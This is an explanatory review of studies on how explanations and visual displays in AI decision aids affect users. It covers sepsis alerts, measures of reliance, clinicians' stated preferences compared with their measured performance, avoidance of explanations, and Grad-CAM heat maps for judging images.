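# Explanations and visual displays in AI decision aids: what users prefer and what helps them decide

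## What does an AI decision aid show, and how is the effect of an explanation measured?

An AI decision aid is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person making a decision. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, and lenders use them to help judge loan applications. A person makes the final decision because the software makes mistakes and someone has to be accountable for the result. This works only if the person can tell good advice from bad, and a prediction alone gives them little basis for judging it. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which here means anything else on the screen that accounts for or supports the output. Explainable AI, the research field that designs and tests these additions, developed around the expectation that people will make better use of a system's advice if they can see the reasons for it.

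### One screen and its parts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment makes a large difference. In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using a sepsis alert that runs on COMPOSER, a neural network. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the alert works. Every hour, the software collects a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medication, and computes a risk score for sepsis within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. It warns that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis and shows the model's top reasons. The nurse chooses "no infection suspected", "treatment or workup in progress" or "will notify the doctor immediately", and can message the doctor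 from the same window.

When a decision aid warns a nurse about sepsis, the warning is the output and the list of reasons for it is the explanation. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, found that temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate were among the inputs that most raised the score from COMPOSER, their sepsis prediction model. The evidence is the measurements themselves, such as the patient's temperature curve and blood results, which the nurse can look up without relying on the model.

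Many aids also show a confidence figure, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. Users may confuse this with a risk score, which is also a probability, and read a 70% risk of sepsis as 70% confidence in the output. COMPOSER handles uncertainty by marking a patient "indeterminate" when the data look too unlike the cases in its training set. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that sends an alert for scores above 0.75 and uses a language model to check scores between 0.50 and 0.75 again. Perhaps the most useful number for a nurse is the share of alerts that are right, which was about one in five in earlier testing of COMPOSER with the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases.

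Some aids also give an actionable recommendation, an output that names a next step rather than only a risk or a label. The Ochsner hospital system shows its sepsis alert only for patients in the top two of four risk categories. According to *Alert to Action*, it pairs the alert with a checklist and a timer in the patient's record. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) developed models that make such recommendations.

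In the five months after the San Diego alert went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from a statistical projection of earlier months. The study had no control group, so other changes could have contributed. A different alert, CONCERN, has been tested in a randomised trial. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN computes hourly risk scores from how often and when nurses check on a patient. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in the trial, across 74 hospital units, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the alert and 0.95% without it. But both studies compare a whole aid with no aid. No nurse in San Diego used the alert without its list of reasons, so the study cannot show whether the list contributed anything. Isolating the effect of an explanation requires two groups who receive the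 same predictions, one with the explanation and one without.

### Forms of explanation

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. An example of a global explanation is a model card, a short document on a model's training data, intended use and known biases. Almost all the experiments surveyed included some local explanation, because a user who has to accept or reject one recommendation needs information about that recommendation.

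- A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced a prediction, so that a red patch might cover the lower part of one lung on a chest X-ray. Papers also call it a saliency map. The equivalent for text is a passage with the influential words highlighted.
- A factor chart displays how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, usually as bars. On a sepsis alert, a long bar in one direction might stand for a fast heart rate and a short one in the other direction for a normal blood pressure.
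- Similar cases are past examples that resemble the case at hand. A loan officer might see three earlier applicants with comparable income and debt, two of whom repaid, and reason from there.
- A counterfactual is a statement of the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction: with 3,000 euros more in yearly income, the model would have predicted repayment. Usage varies, and Ziadeh and Knoche apply the word to any evidence that runs against the recommendation.
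- A written explanation gives reasons in a sentence or a paragraph. Language models can now produce one for almost any prediction, right or wrong.

Designers also choose how users access this material. A dashboard puts several explanations on one screen, where the user inspects them by pointing and clicking. A conversational interface is a chat window where the user asks the system about its prediction. Any of the forms above can use progressive disclosure, which means showing a short summary first and more detail in steps or on request.

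*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies from 100 articles. Of the 85 articles that described their design, about half tested explanations that users could manipulate and half tested static ones. The interactive designs included 21 dashboards and only 4 chatbots, but the search ended in January 2024, so the review misses most of the recent work on chat.

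### What studies measure

A claim that an explanation "works" can refer to several different outcomes. Preference is which display people choose or rate highest. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Felt understanding is people's own rating of how well they follow the system. Tested understanding is how well they do on a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting what the model will do with a new case. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that match a known correct answer. Time is how long the decision takes.

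The last outcome is cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. It is usually measured with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and these comparisons set each scale's weight in the overall score. Many later studies skip that step and take a plain average, or use the mental demand scale alone. Because the ratings reflect effort as people felt it, a low score may mean that a display made the work easier, or that people stopped thinking and accepted what was on the screen. When load is too high, some users simply follow the AI and others stop using it, according to Ziadeh and Knoche.

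Researchers mostly measure the effect of explanations by self-report. Zhang and colleagues counted 126 measurements of explanations across their studies, and only 13 came from logged behaviour such as clicks or viewing time. Ten concerned whether an explanation was understandable, and two concerned whether a user could reproduce the system's reasoning. In an example item for the latter, people rate whether they *believe* they could give a similar explanation, so it too measures how well they feel they understand.

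*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as what a person observably does with the advice. Trust is the outcome that readers most easily mistake for a measure of behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one suggestion. People's reports of their own reliance can also differ from their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

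### Deciding twice

To measure how advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. The standard method comes from older research on human advisers. Participants first decide a case alone, then see the AI output, with or without an explanation, and decide again. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a design with steps like these.

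Schemmer and colleagues based two rates on this design, and both have become common. The rates count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, because when the two agree, it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

Schemmer and colleagues define relative AI reliance as the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Each failure to switch is underreliance, which means rejecting the system when it is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Each failure to keep it is overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who could perfectly sort good advice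 from bad would score 1 on each.

Their own experiment measured these rates, with 199 participants in the final analysis. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received AI advice after giving a first answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's prediction. Correct switching was 30% without the highlights and 39% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Correct holding was 72% without them and 69% with them, with no detectable difference. Average trust was practically identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

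The design differs from real use because participants must commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, which may make them think harder or cling to what they first said. A nurse in San Diego does not write down a guess before the alert appears. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or paid online workers, not the professionals who would use such aids.

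### A hundred cases

An invented example shows why it is useful to measure two rates instead of only counting correct decisions. Suppose a person and an AI system judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 80 and the person, working alone, in 70. Both are right in 56 cases, only the AI in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6. The person then sees the AI's advice with one of two explanations, the second more persuasive than the first. Assume that the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

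| Cases | Correct after the first explanation | Correct after the more persuasive one |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (56) | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right (24) | 18 | 22 |
| Only the person right (14) | 7 | 3 |
| Both wrong (6) | 0 | 0 |
| Total (100) | 81 | 81 |

Accuracy is 81% with either explanation, well below the 94% a person would reach by always telling good advice from bad. With the persuasive explanation, correct switching rises from 75% (18 of 24) to 92% (22 of 24), but correct holding falls from 50% (7 of 14) to 21% (3 of 14). It therefore removes four errors of underreliance and adds four of overreliance. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the seven correctly held cases are cancers that a doctor spotted and the AI missed, overlooking four of them is serious.

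The example also shows a problem with the term "appropriate reliance", which has more than one definition. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports one common definition, that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead require that the person with the AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Both explanations meet that requirement, at 81 against 80 and 70, even though with one of them the person gives in to wrong advice in 11 of 14 cases.

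A researcher who saw only the final decisions, and not the first answers, would find that under the first explanation the person followed correct advice in 74 of 80 cases (93%) and rejected wrong advice in 7 of 20 (35%). The 56 cases in which the person already agreed with the correct advice inflate the first figure, and the 6 cases that the person would have got wrong anyway lower the second.

Experiments have found this kind of trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included example cases led to more correct switching than explanations by input factors alone, but less correct holding than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, in a single stage with the AI's advice visible from the start.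 One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. Acceptance of correct advice was also higher in the second group (77.4% versus 67.8%), but rejection of wrong advice was lower (35.4% versus 43.8%). The difference in rejection is less certain, because the experiment's four groups did not differ detectably on the wrong-advice cases. Still, the overall pattern is close to what we would expect if people had just agreed with the AI more often.

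Agreeing with the AI more often raised participants' accuracy because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75%. Participants who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%. If the AI had been right in only half the cases and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 56% in both groups. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know how often the AI was right on the cases in the experiment, and researchers often choose that number themselves. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had a model with 86% accuracy and picked reviews so that it was right on half of them.

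### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its output. An explanation that does is called faithful. One that people find convincing is called plausible, whether or not it is faithful.

A sepsis model might learn to raise a patient's score when a doctor has already ordered a certain blood test, because patients with that order tend to turn out to have sepsis. A written explanation that cited fever and a racing pulse would persuade most nurses, but it would be wrong about the model if the score barely depended on either. A factor chart with "blood test ordered" at the top would look odd but be faithful to the model. It would also be more useful, because the nurse could see that the alert mostly reflects a suspicion the doctor already had.

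An explanation can have one of these two properties without the other because it is often produced by a separate procedure. Many heat maps and factor charts approximate a model too complicated to display, and a written explanation need not draw on the model at all. For one condition of the experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which also used genuine and fake reviews, the researchers gave ChatGPT a review and a label and asked it to explain briefly why the review deserved that label. The resulting text can point to real features of the review, but it contains no information about how a classifier arrived at the label. ChatGPT would probably have argued just as fluently for the opposite label if the prompt had included that one instead. Readers are unlikely to notice this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people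 tended to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

User ratings also can't establish whether an explanation describes the model correctly. Of the 23 measurements of explanations' inherent qualities that Zhang and colleagues counted, 14 concerned accuracy or fidelity, and studies collected most such measurements by questionnaire. Users can judge whether an explanation fits the case but can't see how the model works, so a high rating is mainly evidence that the explanation is plausible. In one of the example items, users judge whether an explanation represented the actual fault in a ventilation unit, which checks the explanation against the machine rather than the model. A more direct test is to change only the input that the explanation ranks first and see whether the model's output changes. If a chart ranks heart rate first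 but the score stays the same whatever the heart rate, the chart is wrong about the model.

An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and it can then be valuable because it shows the user the bad reason behind the prediction. Raees and Papangelis describe how Katelyn Morrison and colleagues extended the two reliance rates by scoring the explanation's correctness separately from the prediction's. The extension distinguishes cases that the basic scheme groups together. For example, a nurse might dismiss a correct alert because the reason given for it is wrong and does not fit the patient.

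## What do users say they want, and does it match what helps them?

Designers of decision aids usually begin by interviewing future users about what they would like to see, showing them a mock-up of the screen and revising it to fit their comments. Most of what researchers know about preferred displays comes from studies of this kind, many of them with hospital staff. Far fewer studies have recorded both which display people preferred and how well they decided with it, and only those can show whether the display users like is also the one that helps them.

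### What hospital staff ask for

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of what hospital staff think of decision aids with explanations. All 16 used interviews or focus groups, and 15 had 22 participants or fewer. Ten tested prototypes, and only four examined an aid that a hospital had already introduced.

Most aids showed how much each input mattered, often in charts made with SHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution to a prediction. Five studies described SHAP specifically, and in four, staff had trouble reading the charts or the values. They mostly asked for changes to how the information was arranged.

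| Request | Studies (of 16) | Reason staff gave |
|---|---|---|
| Group related inputs | 3 | Less to read, and easier to see which body system drives the risk |
| Put the inputs that add most risk first | 2 | Important inputs are hard to find in an unordered list |
| Tables or bar charts for risk | 2 | Quicker than paragraphs |
| Line graphs for measurements over time | 2 | A trend takes less effort to see in a graph |
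| Whole-number percentages | 2 | A figure like 58.6% suggests more precision than the evidence supports |
| Patient's history and results beside the prediction | 4 | Staff otherwise have to look them up separately |
| Summary first, details on demand | 4 | Readers can decide how much to read |

The counts show how many studies each request came up in. Nobody asked all the participants about the same options, so a low count does not mean that everyone else disagreed. The studies also overlap, since two tested the same model for predicting complications after surgery. Van Dort and colleagues call their own design recommendations preliminary. Four studies used more than one explanation method, but participants compared the methods in only one of them, and no favourite emerged. The review is therefore better evidence of what irritates people about factor charts than of what they would choose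 instead.

In nine of the studies, staff wanted explanations so they could check the output. In eight, they wanted something to act on, such as a suggested next step or a list of factors they could change. One participant saw no point in listing a history of hypertension, because no treatment can undo it.

Van Dort and colleagues found that clinicians commonly used factor charts to look for things to treat, although developers had not designed most of the models for that. This is risky because a factor chart does not show what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed one of the inputs. For example, if fever raised a sepsis score, a drug that lowers temperature would probably lower the score too, but the infection would remain.

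Displaying patient context can also mislead users. In one of the 16 studies, seven physicians tried a tool that scored the severity of COVID-19 from a chest X-ray and showed vital signs and laboratory results nearby. Physicians wrongly assumed that the score took those data into account. A physician who believes this may not weigh the vital signs separately.

### Who wants an explanation, and when

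In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, one of the studies in the review, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) looked closely at differences between users. They held three focus groups with 21 paediatric intensive care nurses and physicians. The participants criticised five mock-ups that explained a child's predicted risk of dying in hospital, then filled in a questionnaire about the design options.

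The nurses and physicians all wanted less to process, for example one bar for all the blood pressure measurements instead of a bar for each. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display with information they could act on or use to justify calling a physician. Physicians preferred a display they could explore, with individual risk factors available on demand. Participants who knew more about predictive modelling also asked how the developers had built the model and how it compared with existing scores.

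The focus groups also showed why context matters so much to clinicians. A low coma-scale score raises the predicted risk of death, but it means little if the child is sedated. A predicted risk of 40% is more worrying when the baseline risk is 2%. Barda and colleagues revised their display in response to these comments but did not test whether it helped anyone make better decisions.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians considered explanations unnecessary for basic decisions such as allocating a bed, ordering a routine blood test or giving pain relief, and more useful for patients with complicated conditions. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be short and optional. The paper also reports that junior staff need explanations more than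 senior staff, who would mostly consult one when an alert contradicted their own view. This is plausible, but only two participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once staff have seen it perform well. This conclusion rests on participants' predictions. Each participant was interviewed only once, and none had experience with an AI-driven decision aid, so they could not report from experience that their need for explanations had faded.

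The interviews included a mock-up of an alert for patients about to deteriorate. It came with two lists of three factors, each produced by a different explanation method. For one patient, the first list put the vital sign that had triggered the ward's alarm at the top, while the second left it out. The disagreement did not trouble participants much, because they would examine the patient either way. Six of them trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. But the researchers had deliberately picked cases in which the AI was right, so we can't tell from these interviews how staff would respond to a false alarm with convincing reasons, which is where an explanation could do the most harm.

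Other clinicians have also cared more about whether an explanation made clinical sense than about technical detail. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* reports interviews about devices that use AI to adjust treatment of the nervous system automatically. The clinicians did not need full disclosure of the algorithm to trust the devices, but they wanted reasons that were meaningful for the patient in front of them.

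Twelve of the 14 Australian participants said that agreement with their own thinking made them trust a tool more. This preference for plausible explanations can work against faithful ones. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found a similar preference among people judging explanations of loan decisions. Many looked for factors they already believed in, such as income and employment, and some dismissed gender, marriage and age as irrelevant to the AI's decision. If the model did rely on gender, these participants would probably have preferred an invented explanation about income to a faithful one.

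### Choosing a favourite from a mock-up

Perfusionists run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery and have to respond quickly to changes in blood pressure, oxygen and temperature. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists on the design of a future AI adviser. Four of them took part in sessions comparing three explanations: a decision tree, in which a series of yes/no checks led to the recommended action; a table with a probability for each possible action; and a counterfactual.

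The perfusionists preferred the decision tree. One said it helped them construct their own decision. That makes sense, since a perfusionist can go through the tree's checks without the AI, whereas a 70% probability for one action has no comparable steps to verify.

Four people are too few to establish what perfusionists in general prefer. Even if all four chose the tree, a 95% confidence interval for the share of perfusionists who would choose it would reach down to about 40%. That calculation assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited these unpaid volunteers through professional networks and social media. Clinical experts on the research team, not an AI, wrote the recommendations and explanations by hand, so the trees could be as tidy as an expert's reasoning. A tree that approximated a real neural network might be much larger or less faithful to the network.

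In a later phase, five perfusionists completed 84% of their assigned tasks, such as finding patient information or requesting the explanation for a recommendation. This completion rate measures whether people can operate the screen. Seelam and colleagues write that further research has to establish whether decision trees improve understanding, reliance or clinical performance.

Mock-ups are good for finding faults. If a clinician has to ask whether "PPM" means permanent pacemaker, the designer should change the label without needing an experiment. Interviews also reveal constraints a designer might not have guessed, such as that perfusionists may have no time to answer a compulsory prompt during an operation. But participants usually make no decisions that anyone scores, so researchers can't tell which display led to better ones. Participants are also only imagining how they would use a display,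 in a quiet room with a researcher's full attention. One clinician in Barda and colleagues' focus groups worried about the mental gymnastics a display would demand at three in the morning.

A larger survey gives a better estimate of what people like, but it still doesn't show what helps them decide. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared explanation formats for automated decisions about loans and online advertisements. For approved loans, respondents preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual, which states what would have to change for the decision to be different. For refused loans, there was no detectable difference in preference between the three formats. This pattern is reasonable because a counterfactual is more useful to someone whose loan was refused.

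*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* says in its abstract that counterfactuals are popular among academics but unpopular among users. However, participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* liked contrastive and counterfactual explanations because they offered comparisons. Designers therefore can't assume that users in general will like or dislike counterfactuals.

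### Declining to look

People may also say they want explanations and then not open them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested what people choose when a free explanation is available. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

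Participants were randomly assigned to one of two bonus schemes. Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, lists these as a fixed $0.50 and $1.00 that depended on repayment. Before deciding, most participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's risk score, and some could also choose whether to see the score itself. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations.

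Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap was clearest when they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost vanished in another version, where Chan replaced those details with an arbitrary one. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), gives that detail as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. A general dislike of reading can't explain the difference between the two versions, because the explanation would have taken about as long to read in both.

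A better account is that some participants avoided the explanation because it could make the profitable choice uncomfortable. When it showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. That meant risking their bonus by giving money to someone the AI expected to default. Participants who did not look could follow the AI without knowing whether its assessment was biased, which Chan calls willful ignorance.

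The participants were not professional loan officers and had at most a dollar at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply in a bank. An intensive care nurse also has less reason to fear learning why an alert went off. But the experiment shows that demand for an explanation depends on what people expect to find in it and who bears the consequences. A question like "would you want to know the reasons?" does not capture these influences.

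The second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) removed the fairness problem and measured how much people would pay for an explanation that could help them earn more. Participants predicted whether a past borrower, whom the AI had labelled high risk, had repaid a loan. They could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main reason for the label. Chan planned for 1,000 participants. Half would see any explanation they bought before they made their prediction, and half would see it afterwards, when it could satisfy their curiosity but not improve their answer.

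Everyone bid twice. Between the two bids, participants read a private note, which explained that the borrower's two-year employment gap came from an accredited training programme and not from a dismissal. The note should have made the explanation more valuable to anyone who could still use it:

- Before reading the note, a participant has little use for the main reason. The borrower is high risk according to the AI, and the participant has no information with which to dispute it.
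- After reading the note, the participant needs to know whether the employment gap was the main reason. If it was, the AI probably treated a training course as a dismissal, and the participant should discount the label.
- If the main reason was something else, such as low income, the note is irrelevant and the label stands.

Yet bids fell by 25.6% after people read the note. They rose, by 23.7%, only when participants first completed a short tutorial on this reasoning. Participants always bid without the note first, so some of the fall could reflect waning interest, but the tutorial group bid in the same order and their bids rose. Chan concludes that people undervalue explanations even when these complement what they know and would improve their accuracy.

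The same thing could easily happen in a hospital. A nurse who knows that a patient's heart is racing because of a panic attack has good reason to check whether heart rate drove a sepsis alert. But a nurse who reasons as Chan's participants did will think that knowing something the system doesn't makes the explanation unnecessary, and will tell an interviewer who asks that it isn't useful.

### Preference and performance in the same people

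The few experiments that measured both preference and performance give no grounds for using the first as a substitute for the second. The best known is reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar plates whose fat content it knew or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation gave people a chance to catch mistakes, for example when the AI took churros for sweet potato fries or listed bacon where there was none.

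In the first online experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simplified exercise that researchers use in place of the real decision. They saw the correct answer and predicted what the AI would decide, and they trusted and preferred the similar plates. In the second online experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's recommendation in front of them. They trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar plates.

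Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the reversal. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim or ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues also ran an in-person study in which participants thought aloud while deciding, and found that doing so may make people put in more effort than they normally would. Seelam and colleagues also had their perfusionists think aloud, as did two of the studies in the hospital review. Participants in these studies may have examined the explanations more carefully than they would at work.

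How well users feel they understand an aid is no more reliable as a guide to what helps them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with an AI aid, but participants did not feel they understood the aid better. They rated their understanding at 5.20 for the Centor score, a short checklist doctors already use for sore throats, and 4.82 for the AI with example cases. With figures on the AI's performance, the rating was 4.68.

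People can also use their understanding to overrule good advice. MIT Sloan describes research on staff who allocated stock for a retailer and received recommendations from either an algorithm they could interpret or one they could not. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, staff changed the interpretable algorithm's recommendations in ways that led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue. They did not question the other algorithm, but they knew that colleagues had helped develop and test it, so interpretability may not be the only reason for the difference.

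In the most detailed recent comparison, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated lung cases with suggestions from a conversational AI. They chose one of three diagnoses for each case. Every doctor used all four explanation formats with both a more reliable AI and a less reliable one. At the end, 18 doctors named a favourite format and four could not choose.

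| Format | Doctors who preferred it | Trust (out of 5) | Cognitive load (NASA-TLX) | Seconds per case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 8 | 4.17 | 7.92 | 92 | 96.4% |
| Decision tree | 5 | 4.05 | 6.87 | 93 | 97.3% |
| Table | 3 | 3.02 | 7.34 | 88 | 96.8% |
| Flowchart | 2 | 3.53 | 8.35 | 106 | 95.5% |

Highlighted text was the most popular and most trusted format, but doctors found the decision tree less demanding and were fastest on average with the table, which they trusted least. The flowchart was the least popular format and also the slowest and most tiring, so doctors' preferences did match the results for the worst option. Doctors who chose highlighted text said they were used to it from other conversational AI and that it kept the full details of the case in view. Familiarity helps when someone first uses a system, but it would probably matter less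 after a month with another format.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between formats. With 220 diagnoses per format, the best and worst differed by about four cases. Doctors were right 95.5% of the time even with the less reliable AI, so explanations could do little to raise or lower accuracy. With the decision tree, doctors took 79 seconds per case when the AI was more reliable and 107 seconds when it was less reliable, perhaps because they then checked its advice more thoroughly. Testing whether the format doctors like best makes them less accurate would require harder cases, with AI errors that doctors often miss.

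## Do heat maps help people judge images?

Explanations have more room to help people judge images than they had in Chu and colleagues' comparison, where doctors nearly always got the simulated cases right. Radiologists overlook small lesions, factory inspectors pass faulty circuit boards, and both sometimes accept a wrong verdict from software. The usual explanation for software's verdict on an image is a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. Grad-CAM, a method for making heat maps, appeared in 20 of them, more than any other method.

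### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks pass an image through layers of filters, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and filters in later layers to more complex ones, such as a round shadow with a blurred border. The responses of one filter form a grid, the feature map, with high numbers where the pattern is present. Grad-CAM works from the feature maps of the last layer of filters:

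1. The software runs the image through the network and stores the last feature maps, along with the score for the class of interest, such as "lung lesion".
2. For every cell of every feature map, it computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each map to get one weight per map. A positive weight means that the pattern raises the score.
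3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
4. It sets negative numbers to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

As a formula, this is

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $\alpha_k$ its weight, $Z$ the number of cells in it and $y$ the score. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $L$ is the finished heat map.

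Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 cells. The first map's gradients are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map's weight is −0.2, so its pattern counts against the class.

| Cell | First map | Second map | 0.5 × first | −0.2 × second | Sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
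| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The finished heat map is strongest at the bottom right, half as strong at the top left and blank elsewhere. The strongest response in either feature map, the 3 at the top right, doesn't appear because it counted against the class. Someone looking at the heat map can't distinguish that cell from one where the network detected nothing.

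Step 3 also discards which pattern was present. A red patch at the base of a lung would look the same whether it came from a lesion, a crossing rib or a tube. The heat map shows where the network detected something that raised the score, but not what it detected or why that should count as a sign of disease. A radiologist who sees nothing wrong under the red patch has to guess whether the network detected something too faint for the eye or made a mistake. The patch is also blurred, because the last feature maps often have only about 7 × 7 cells for the whole image, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion.

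### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that heat maps can help. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In a separate online experiment, 113 US radiologists each judged 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed a lung lesion. In both experiments, all participants saw the same AI score for each image, from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect or lesion. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map.

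The main outcome was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of sound items they approved. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because someone who approved every image without looking would have been right 86% of the time.

| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
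| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

With heat maps, balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points for the boards (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points for the X-rays (1.1 to 8.3), with no detectable change in speed. Factory workers who had heat maps followed more of the AI's correct verdicts and overruled more of its wrong ones, and 73% of them did better than the AI alone.

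The radiologists' results are less reassuring. Those with heat maps did better than the others because they raised fewer false alarms, about 10 each among the 43 clear X-rays instead of about 14, going by the reported averages. They found no more lesions, and they overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes. As in the used-car experiment, they seem to have gained mainly by agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

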